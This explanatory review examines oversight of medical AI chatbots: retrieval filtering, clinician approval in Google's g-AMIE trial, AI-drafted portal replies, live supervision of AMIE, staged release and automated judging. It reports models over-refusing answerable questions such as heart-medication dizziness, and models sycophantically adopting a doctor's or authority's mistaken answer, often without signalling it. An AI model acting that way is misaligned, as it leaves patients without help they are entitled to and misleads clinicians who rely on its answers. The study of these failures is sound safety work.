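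In a test with 109 questions, the sorting step blocked all 26 that the system should not have answered. It also refused 12 of the 83 that it could have answered, including one about what to do when heart medication causes dizziness. A patient who asked this would get a message recommending a professional, possibly at night when none is available, because the developers want the system to cover the hours when nurses are off duty. The search put the right page among its top seven results for more than 90% of the questions it was meant to handle. But GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions from the same web pages, which makes them easier to match than a patient's own words. No clinician took part in the evaluation.

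A library can also be too small. When Kim and colleagues limited the search to medical reference works, accuracy on the *JAMA* cases fell, and only the full mixed library helped with every type of question. Ive and colleagues narrow the search further by having the model pick a single guideline. The model then picks line numbers, and ordinary software prints those lines word for word, so the answer cannot contain invented text. This method recovered up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. When the model was told to select only the minimum safe set of sentences, its answers were more precise but systematically left things out. The design also assumes that each question belongs to one guideline. If the model picks the headache guideline for the woman, it cannot use the guideline on care after childbirth.

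Labelling passages takes far more work at the start. Kim and colleagues trained their filter using expert labels on 3,200 passages, which had required 30,784 separate judgements. Training raised the small model's F1 score from 0.52 to 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o. A filter with a score of 0.62 still makes many mistakes.

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the time involved. In the study, 36 physician trainees answered exam-style questions and then marked each sentence of the case description as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. Judging sentences about a patient is similar to judging passages from a library. Each question took 3.28 minutes on average, and the trainees labelled questions 6,224 times, so the work took about 340 hours. The finished dataset has 1,300 questions. More than half of the labelling was unusable because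 the trainee had got the question wrong.

In a study by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's relevance labels matched the trainees' in only 47.7% of cases. Models tended to focus on extreme laboratory values that were irrelevant to the question, and sometimes missed subtle clues. Most of the models became more accurate when the researchers deleted everything except the highly relevant sentences. This improvement probably overstates what a human screener could achieve in practice, because the researchers kept labels only from trainees who had answered correctly, and the deletions therefore hinted at the answer.

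**Approving passages for a single question** is the closest check but has the weakest evidence. None of these studies tested it with clinicians and live questions. Such trials are probably rare, because most research on medical RAG never reaches a working service. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies published up to May 2026 and found that 89% had tested their systems only offline and only 30% had evaluated retrieval separately from the answer.

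The costs can at least be estimated, using the trainees' pace as a rough guide for approval:

| Where the expert works | Time | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the library | About 75 minutes to read 25 short guidelines | Once, and again at each update |
| Labelling for a filter | About 340 hours for 1,300 questions | Once, and again if the library or type of question changes |
| Approving passages | About 55 hours per 1,000 questions | For as long as the service runs |

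A service that receives 1,000 questions a day would spend as much time on approvals in a week as the trainees spent on the whole dataset. The earlier worked example also allowed three minutes for a clinician to deal with a deferred question. If approving the sources takes as long as answering the patient, a service needs a good reason to prefer approval.

One possible reason is that a clinician can notice when the right passage is missing. A filter can only remove passages, and nearly a third of the questions in the test by Kim and colleagues had no passages worth keeping. A clinician can reject all 16 passages and search again. To do this reliably, the clinician needs something like a list of must-have statements. For the woman with the headache, the list would cover the need for urgent assessment, the blood pressure reading and the cases in which ibuprofen is unsuitable. Sixteen passages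 on ibuprofen for adults could each look reasonable and still support neither of the first two items, and a clinician who checked only whether each passage was on topic would approve them all.

### The doctor's opinion as part of the input

Notes and messages often contain a clinician's opinion along with the facts, and the model reads both. *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gave three small models, all now obsolete, 445 yes-or-no questions about medical research, together with a simulated physician's answer. Without the physician's answer, the models were right about 80% to 85% of the time.

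When the physician was always wrong, Llama 2 was right between 14% and 57% of the time, depending on the example conversations in the prompt. When the wrong answer came with a plausible explanation written by GPT-4, Llama 2 was right at most 5% of the time. Mistral had partly learned to disagree with the physician rather than judge the answer independently. It scored 85% to 95% when the physician was always wrong and gave no explanation, but only 43% to 70% when the physician was always right, well below its score alone.

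Current models still follow a mistaken authority. Linzmayer and Elhadad added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option or stated that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the made-up evidence and 49% of the time after the bare statement. The two open models tested also chose the wrong option more often after the bare statement.

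When the statement was attributed to an authority, it raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 53 points when it had no particular source and 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) similarly found that models were more likely to adopt a doctor's specific mistake when the doctor was more senior, although the effect was smaller for Qwen3.7-plus.

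A clinician who reads the answer will often see no sign that an added sentence has corrupted it. In 87% of cases, GPT-5.4's answer did not mention the bare statement, and 61% of those answers were wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another model look for corrupted answers. It caught 78% of them when it could read an open model's full reasoning and had guidance on what to look for, but no more than 32% from the answers alone. The companies behind the leading closed models do not release the full reasoning, so a hospital that uses those models can check only the answer.

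This makes a model's agreement with a doctor weak evidence that the doctor is right. The 2026 paper *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician's first guess could steer the model, whose confident reply would then seem to confirm the guess. It suggests describing the case neutrally first and recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before sharing either one. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and withholding a correct opinion has a drawback, since all three models in the test by Linzmayer and Elhadad chose the right answer at least 88% of the time when the added sentence pointed to it.

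The woman's record could easily contain such an opinion. In the similar real case described earlier, clinicians had attributed the headache to the spinal anaesthetic. Under the suggested procedure, the model would receive the delivery date, the symptoms and any blood pressure readings, and would answer before it was given that explanation.

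## Clinician approval before advice reaches the patient

Even after careful triage and context screening, a model can write a bad answer, and a clinician who reads it before the patient does can stop it. This review can be asynchronous, so a patient can describe her headache at midnight and a physician can open the case at eight. Google has run a detailed trial of this arrangement with actors as the patients. Many hospitals already use a simpler version, in which software drafts replies to patients' messages. Research on that version is mostly about clinicians' time.

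### A consultation in two halves

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) that may question patients but may not advise them. Diagnosing an individual and planning treatment are regulated activities that licensed professionals must review and approve, as Stutz and Harris point out in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (2025). So g-AMIE collects the history and leaves the advice to a primary care physician, who stays accountable for it. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model well behind today's, and works in four steps:

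1. One agent takes the history. It asks about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family, then puts more targeted questions to tell the likely diagnoses apart. At the end it summarises what it has heard, asks for corrections, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
2. A second agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to this patient, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts.
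3. A third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (possible diagnoses, with reasons) and Plan (next steps). It then turns the note into a plain-language draft message for the patient.
4. A physician reads the case, edits the note and message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

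The second agent is there because a model trained to be helpful may give advice despite its instructions, for example when a worried patient asks whether a symptom could be cancer. But advice can be hard to distinguish from information. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on only 80%. Gemini then matched the final labels 96% of the time, but this test was probably easier than the real task because the researchers had based those labels on the two students who agreed most with each other.

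The rule can also delay urgent advice. Telling the woman with the headache to go to hospital tonight is a recommendation tailored to her, so g-AMIE would have to leave it to the physician. If she writes at midnight and nobody opens the case until eight, she waits eight hours for that advice. A service with this design needs an exception for emergencies, or a triage step that runs first and can send her straight to hospital.

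### The review screen

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen, which Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit. The chief complaint is at the top, the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript.

All ten physicians wanted easy access to the transcript. The note is the model's interpretation of the conversation, and a mistake in it can look like a fact about the patient. In one trial case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, as less likely. The reasoning in such a note can be coherent, so the physician needs the patient's own words to find the error.

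The transcript also shows which questions nobody asked. The agent that writes the note must put "N/A" under any heading the conversation did not cover, which is a useful warning. But the headings for patient background are past illnesses, surgery, medicines, allergies and social history, with none for pregnancy or childbirth, so a note about the woman could have every heading filled and still leave out the birth. A physician who scanned the transcript for a question about pregnancy would find the gap, but reading transcripts takes some of the time the note is supposed to save.

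### The trial

The researchers chose the conditions for the 60 scenarios and had a clinical examination laboratory write each scenario, with an answer key of recommended next steps and a checklist of red-flag questions. The researchers also added objective findings that the actors could report themselves. UK guidance expects physician associates to handle only half of the conditions on their own. Actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once each with g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human groups (20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants) worked under the same ban on giving advice and wrote their own notes and draft messages.

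Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases as if they were responsible for the patients. They were not told who had taken the history, but some may have guessed because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the others. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
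|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Reviewer accepted the draft message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits failed to improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

The remaining 10% of g-AMIE's conversations were borderline. In one, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The raters found that g-AMIE never definitely gave advice, while physicians did so in 15% of scenarios and nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 5%. One physician, for example, told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine to have blood tests so that the dose could change, before any reviewer had seen the plan. Only one rater judged each conversation, and the students'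 disagreements suggest that another rater might have classified some conversations differently.

g-AMIE also covered more of the ten red-flag items listed for each scenario, 64.2% against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. A good clinician would not ask about all ten, so the target is not 100%. Still, a system that skips about a third of them could easily skip the question about a recent birth.

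g-AMIE's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 91.7% of scenarios. An automatic rater running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model as g-AMIE, produced the figures for diagnostic accuracy. Matching a diagnosis to a known answer is fairly simple, and the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses, so the ranking is probably right even if the exact percentages are not. g-AMIE's plans were much less complete, covering 38.5% of the next steps in the scenarios' answer keys, only slightly more than the human groups' plans (32.9% and 34.1%).

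The 93.3% acceptance rate is only partly reassuring because it includes messages that the reviewer had rewritten, and the only alternative to accepting was to call for a follow-up consultation. The independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision favourably in just 50.0% of g-AMIE's scenarios, and in 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The comparison is rough because it spans two studies, but if it holds, a physician could approve five cases in the time of three consultations. That saving would be valuable in a clinic but far too small for a public chatbot. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Reviewers said in interviews that editing was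 mentally demanding.

### Why the edits didn't help

The independent physicians rated each list of diagnoses before and after the reviewer's edits. Converting the percentages to counts, the edits improved g-AMIE's list in four scenarios, worsened it in 13 (21.7%), and made no difference in 43. The excess of harmful edits is at the edge of statistical significance in a sign test on the 17 lists that got better or worse. For the early-career physicians, edits improved the list in 12 scenarios.

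This may partly be because g-AMIE's lists started out better, so edits were more likely to make them worse. Vedadi and colleagues mention regression toward the mean, which would have this effect. Reviewers also often edited for other reasons. They shortened the long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses, and some wrote with billing or the next clinician in mind. The scenarios did not specify a clinic or its resources, so a reviewer and a rater could picture different settings and disagree about the right edit. The reviewers also had no training for the task. Vedadi and colleagues expect training to improve the results but have not tested this.

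The reviewers may also have been wrong more often than the system. They had not spoken to the patient, and they were changing a list that was usually right.

The edits had some benefits that a diagnostic score does not measure. About 12.5% of g-AMIE's output contained invented or misremembered details, compared with 21% for the early-career physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the reviewers consistently corrected these errors. Edits also improved the follow-up recommendations but made g-AMIE's choice of tests worse. This suggests that reviewers should spend their time checking facts against the transcript and making sure that someone will see the patient again, rather than reordering the diagnoses. The trial was not designed to test how reliably clinicians catch errors under everyday pressure.

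Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the trial to judge whether AI or clinicians perform better. The patients were actors, the scenarios had known answers, and all consultations took place by text. The human groups had no training in this way of working, which may have suited the physicians especially badly because medical students learn to form a diagnosis while taking the history. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants also had more years of experience than the early-career physicians. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients in a clinic.

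Reviewers were also limited to two buttons on the screen, but they wanted to phone the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care directly. K Health, a commercial virtual clinic that Vedadi and colleagues describe, comes closer to this. Its chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments, then a licensed clinician reviews the transcript and deals with the patient personally. That clinician would have another chance to ask the woman with the headache whether she had recently given birth.

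### Drafted replies in the patient portal

This approval routinely takes place in the patient portal, the website or app patients use to write to their doctors. Patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Clinicians at Washington University in St. Louis and its partner BJC receive more than 5 million patient messages a year, WashU IT reports. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023, and many US health systems have since rolled the feature out broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

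The software reads the incoming message, looks up relevant parts of the record and drafts a reply. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes an early version at the University of California San Diego that handled refills, test results, paperwork and general questions. A draft took 55 seconds on average, and if none was ready after four minutes, the physician saw the message without one. In a New York system, clinicians could start from the draft, start from a blank page or ignore the feature and reply as usual, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

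g-AMIE interviews the patient, but this kind of tool has only one message and whatever it finds in the record. The ibuprofen question would count as a general one, and the draft might mention the birth if the hospital has it on file and the software retrieves it. The draft would be ready in a minute, but the woman would still wait until somebody opened the inbox.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

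The figures below come from *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Stanford), *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025, New York), *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (a Dutch hospital) and another pilot that the review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* summarises.

| Setting | Drafts used | Effect on time |
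|---|---|---|
| Stanford, five weeks in 2023 | 20% | No change in reading, writing or overall reply time |
| New York, 2023–2024 | 19.4% | Turnaround 6.76% shorter |
| Further pilot | 38% | Responses 13 seconds shorter on average |
| Dutch hospital | 58% | Faster writing, slower reading, about the same total |

These rates are far below g-AMIE's 93.3%, but the two are not comparable because a clinician answering a portal message can always write a fresh reply, while g-AMIE's reviewers had to send the message in some form or bring the patient back. "Used" can also mean very different amounts of text. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft put about 86% of its words into their reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed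 to edit the drafts before sending them.

In New York, 80% of the software's drafts were for messages that never got a reply. If the 19.4% refers only to messages that did get one, as it appears to, about four of every 100 drafts contributed to a reply. Changing the model's instructions raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a single style probably won't suit both groups.

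Clinicians may use few AI drafts partly because the drafts are weak. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 cancer-care messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Two systems that the hospital ran itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected drafts from these systems to need less editing. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or test whether the replies were safe to send.

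### Whether drafts save time

The largest study covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which introduced Epic's tool in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that overall turnaround became 8.6% longer after the rollout, while turnaround for replies in which a clinician used the draft was 29.5% shorter. The headline *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) is accurate for replies that used the draft, but it could lead a hospital to expect faster replies overall.

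The two results are compatible if clinicians mainly use drafts for messages they would have answered quickly anyway. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) gives some support for this kind of selection, since an automated check found fewer errors in the drafts that clinicians had chosen to use. The 29.5% therefore likely overstates what a draft saves on a typical message. The 8.6% could partly reflect changes in message volume or staffing over the same period.

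The time clinicians spend reading drafts is easy to overlook, but it can cancel out the time the drafts save. Suppose a draft saves a minute when a clinician uses it, and clinicians use one in five. If they spend 12 seconds looking at every draft, they save no time overall. The San Diego results look similar. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that access to drafts there increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made replies significantly longer. Physicians often kept the pleasantries in a draft but rewrote the substance.

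Savings also depend on who is replying. In the pilot with 38% use, support staff saved 23 seconds per response and clinicians only 3. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports an average saving of about 20 seconds per message in New York, but cautions that the effort of reviewing drafts may cancel it out. Memorial Hermann, a Texas hospital system, uses Epic's tool to draft comments on test results and reports saving nine seconds per comment (Memorial Hermann, 2026). Even if all 55,000 messages it has written with the tool saved that much, the total would be about 138 hours. It also reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up questions about results when the comment had started as a draft. If the drafts caused that drop, it could save more time than the faster writing does, but the figure comes from a press release and clinicians chose when to use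 the drafts.

At Columbia, the tool had no clear effect on after-hours work overall. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, clinicians who used drafts sent a smaller share of their replies after hours, by 3.67 percentage points. For messages that arrived outside working hours, they sent a larger share after hours, by 4.52 points. Drafts may make it easier for clinicians to finish replies before leaving work, and also to answer more messages at home. These results changed somewhat with the definition of working hours, so they are less certain than the turnaround figures.

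Drafts may still make the work feel easier. In the Stanford pilot, clinicians reported a lower task load and less emotional exhaustion even though measurements showed no time saved, perhaps because editing takes less mental effort than writing. This is a benefit if it lasts, but the pilot ran for only five weeks and had no comparison group.

### What clinicians change

Drafts save less time the more a physician has to edit them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians there say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Burdick, who works with the Dartmouth researchers, estimates that a physician has to change less than 30% of a draft to get a substantial benefit, and that changing 75% may take longer than starting from scratch. The related paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), compares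 models' drafts with replies that real clinicians wrote. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the analysis covered more than 146,000 primary-care conversations and that the drafts often missed clinical context. The analysis estimated how much editing the drafts would need but did not measure how long the editing would take.

Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study in which edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while edits to scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital could probably remove many of the scheduling edits by connecting the drafting software to its appointment system. Edits to clinical interpretation are harder to automate, and they are the main reason to have a clinician read the draft.

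Clinicians can also tell the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly or instructing the model. Many of their changes adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Instructing the model took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. If a nurse tells the model to add that the woman gave birth nine days ago, the model may put a warning at the end and leave "ibuprofen is safe for most adults" at the top, so the nurse has to reread the whole message before sending it.

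## Live supervision, staged release and later audit

A live supervisor can step in during a conversation, while a clinician who approves drafts sees it only after it has ended. Live supervision protects the patient soonest but takes the most staff time, so a growing service will eventually have to review fewer cases before release and rely more on checks after it.

### A physician on every call

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) tested Google's AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before the visit. Unlike g-AMIE, which leaves all individual advice to a physician, this version told patients which diagnoses might explain their symptoms.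 If patients asked, it also suggested next steps to discuss at the visit. Research staff then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

Seven internal medicine physicians took turns as supervisors. One of them watched each chat through screen sharing on a video call, with camera and microphone off, and had to interrupt on any of four grounds:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
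- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

When the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call and answered any concerns. AMIE could therefore mislead a patient for a few minutes, but the supervisor could correct the error before the patient hung up. The researchers began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused recruitment while hospital staff read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked. They resumed without changing the protocol.

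No supervisor stopped a chat, but three times a supervisor made a remark to the patient during the chat or at the end of it. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. A count of stopped chats leaves out these remarks, two of which concerned emergencies.

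*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a higher count than the preprint, reporting that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats and noted one made-up statement. It may have counted corrections and additions separately, so that one chat could be counted twice. The number of chats could then be anywhere from three to six, and the preprint's count could still be right, but this is a guess. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) calls the additions "frequent", which neither count supports. Together, these accounts suggest that supervisors never needed to stop a chat and had something to add in roughly 3% to 6% of them.

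The visit itself should have been a second check, but it was less reliable. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 completed visits, and in 16 of them (27%) they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. The share across all 98 visits could be higher or lower. AMIE ran outside the practice's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which sometimes took too long. In those 16 visits, the patient had seen a list of possible diagnoses that the clinician had not. When clinicians did read the material, they found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases and somewhat harmful in one.

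### What zero stops in 100 chats can prove

Suppose that a supervisor would stop a certain share of all such chats, *p*. The chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 100 times. For small rates, this chance is still high:

| True rate of chats needing a stop | Chance of no stops in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a result this clean less than 5% of the time. The cutoff here is 2.95%, so the study shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. At a rate of 3%, a service with 1,000 chats a day would need to stop 30 of them. The result is also consistent with a true rate of zero.

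The upper limit is higher for any one version of AMIE. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, which is plausible, but the evidence for either model alone comes from about 50 chats, which gives an upper limit of nearly 6%.

The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble these ones. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the participants needed emergency care, which was necessary because a patient might wait five days between the chat and the visit. The study also excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, and it required a laptop or desktop computer. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to send a real patient to an emergency department remains unstudied. They add that patients knew a physician was watching,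 which probably discouraged them from testing the chatbot's limits.

Screening by complaint also missed two of the 114 people who started a chat, who had a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that differed from the reason on their chart. The woman with the headache could have entered the study in a similar way. Triage staff would probably have sent her to hospital if they had known about the birth. If they had not known, her chart would have listed a headache, and her safety would have depended on whether AMIE or the supervisor asked about the birth.

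A low stop rate also depends on what supervisors notice. If AMIE omits a question and the supervisor doesn't think of it either, the chat counts as safe.

### Why live supervision stays small

Brodeur and colleagues call their arrangement resource-intensive. A supervisor can watch only one patient at a time, and a different clinician still has to see that patient later. If a chat and debrief took 20 minutes, supervising all 1,452 urgent care visits that the practice scheduled during the study would have taken about 60 eight-hour shifts, or just under two days a week for one physician. At that rate, a service with 1,000 chats a day would need about 42 physicians on shift every day, or about six if they instead spent three minutes reading each finished case.

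Supervisors also spent time on technical support, often helping patients log in and share their screens. About 7% of the people who enrolled could not complete the study because of problems with their devices, even though the researchers had already excluded anyone who had only a phone. Once the chats began, supervisors mostly observed, but in interviews they worried that AMIE might triage urgent cases less accurately and might reinforce a patient's health anxiety.

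Other services supervise in ways that take less staff time. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. The makers of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitored all its responses and contacted patients after an inappropriate one. Physicians or monitors don't have to sit through each conversation, so they can presumably cover several patients at once. The disadvantage is that a patient may act on a reply before anyone objects to it.

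### Reviewing every case at first and fewer later

Staged release is meant to limit the work of supervision by concentrating it at the start. Clinicians review every case until the system has a good enough record, then a share of the cases, then a small sample. The service needs rules for when to reduce review at each stage and when to increase it again if something goes wrong.

If the first stage produces no errors, its size determines which error rates can be ruled out. The table gives the number of consecutive correct cases needed to rule out each error rate with 95% confidence, and the time needed to read them at three minutes a case.

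| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, all correct | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

If reviewers find one error, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 473 cases instead of the 299 needed when they find none. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to detect a system that often makes mistakes, but not to show that it is safe from a rare and fatal one. The reviewed cases must also resemble the ones that follow. Three hundred correct answers about cold remedies are very little evidence about answers on blood thinners, so each type of question needs its own first stage. A change of model also requires a new first stage. Under a strict rule, AMIE's switch from Pro to Flash would have restarted the count.

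What happens at the later stages is less intuitive. Take a service with 1,000 cases a day, an error rate of 1%, and reviewers who choose cases at random and catch every error they see:

| Share reviewed before release | Clinician time per day | Errors that reach patients per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 hours | 0 |
| 20% | 10 hours | 8 |
| 2% | 1 hour | 9.8 |

Once review drops to 20%, most of the protection is gone. The remaining review mainly measures the system's performance, and a smaller sample takes longer to reveal a change. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. Reviewers who read 200 cases a day would find about six errors a day instead of two and would notice within days. Reviewers who read 20 would find about three errors every five days instead of one, which they might attribute to chance for a couple of weeks. To keep protecting patients at the later stages,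 a service has to select cases for review by risk, so it depends on the routing rules used to flag risky cases.

Prescription renewals are an obvious candidate for this approach. The Star's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah quietly launched an automated refill programme earlier in 2026, starting a debate over whether AI is ready for tasks previously reserved for doctors. Many US doctors are wary of it. The American Medical Association's statement *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes between AI as a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine. Much of the disagreement about automated refills is over whether a renewal counts as supporting care or practising medicine.

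The case for automating renewals is that a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, so the system mostly has to check whether anything has changed, which is a narrower job than answering any question. But detecting a change may be the hard part. If the woman with the headache asks to renew an old prescription for high-strength ibuprofen, the drug, dose and patient all match the earlier prescription, and the renewal looks routine unless the system asks about recent events. A reviewer who compares the request only with the earlier prescription would approve it too, and the case would count towards the clean record used to justify less review.

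A staged programme can therefore be judged by how many cases clinicians review for each type of drug, what information they have during review, what counts as an error, and what result would bring back full review. A high rate of agreement between the system and its reviewers is weak evidence without those details.

### Finding rare errors in a sample

Auditors can use the same arithmetic after release. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of an error that affects one answer in 1,000, they must read 2,995 randomly chosen answers, assuming they recognise every error. An auditor who recognises half of them needs to read about twice as many. One example is rarely enough to show a pattern, and finding ten would take more than three times as much reading as finding one.

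Sampling at random from all answers is a poor way to find rare dangers, and auditors can do much better if they know roughly where to look. If 30 of a month's 30,000 answers missed an emergency, a random sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including even one of them. But if 24 of those 30 were replies to a group of 1,500 messages that mention a headache, chest pain or a recent operation, a random sample of 300 from that group would almost certainly include at least one, and about five on average.

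The other six missed emergencies are spread over 28,500 messages that nobody thought suspicious. A targeted audit will never find them, so the service also needs random sampling, which may have to run for a long time before it finds any. It is also the simplest way to estimate the overall error rate. Auditors who found five errors in 300 high-risk messages cannot report 1.7% as the error rate for the whole service.

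An audit can use outcomes as well as transcripts. In the Boston study, three internists reviewed each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and chose a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases. Unlike a transcript, a chart can reveal an illness that neither the patient nor the chatbot mentioned. But chart review is slow, and the final diagnosis is not always certain. Diagnostic tests had confirmed it in only 46 of the 98 cases, and many of the other patients had probably recovered without anyone establishing what was wrong.

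### A model that checks every answer

An automated judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, could check every answer instead of a sample. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared one with physicians at the Mayo Clinic. Between March and August 2026, 112 surgical patients had 1,285 exchanges with an assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from an operation.

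Two physicians first graded each exchange independently and settled any disagreement, sometimes with help from a third. They decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope, then whether the assistant had handled it properly. The judge followed the same two steps. It received the question, the answer, the type of operation and the approved guidance the assistant had retrieved, and it had access to a separate clinical knowledge base. The researchers had refined its instructions on 132 invented questions and did not change them for the real ones.

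The judge gave the same grade as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges. That is well above what a careless judge would score, since one that marked every exchange as a properly answered, in-scope question would have agreed 68.8% of the time. When the grades are reduced to correct and incorrect, the results look like this:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
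| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 | 913 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 928 | 357 | 1,285 |

The assistant did less well than the judge. Physicians marked 357 of its answers (28%) incorrect, a category that includes false statements, incomplete or missing answers, and needless advice to call emergency services.

The judge passed 35 of those 357 answers, or about one in ten. Collaco and colleagues examined the 50 exchanges where the judge had rejected an in-scope answer that physicians accepted. It rejected half of them because the answer was not complete or specific enough, and ten because the answer gave generic emergency advice. They did not analyse the 35 misses in the same way, although those matter more for safety. The table also does not weight errors by severity, so a wrong answer about when to shower counts as much as one about a blood thinner.

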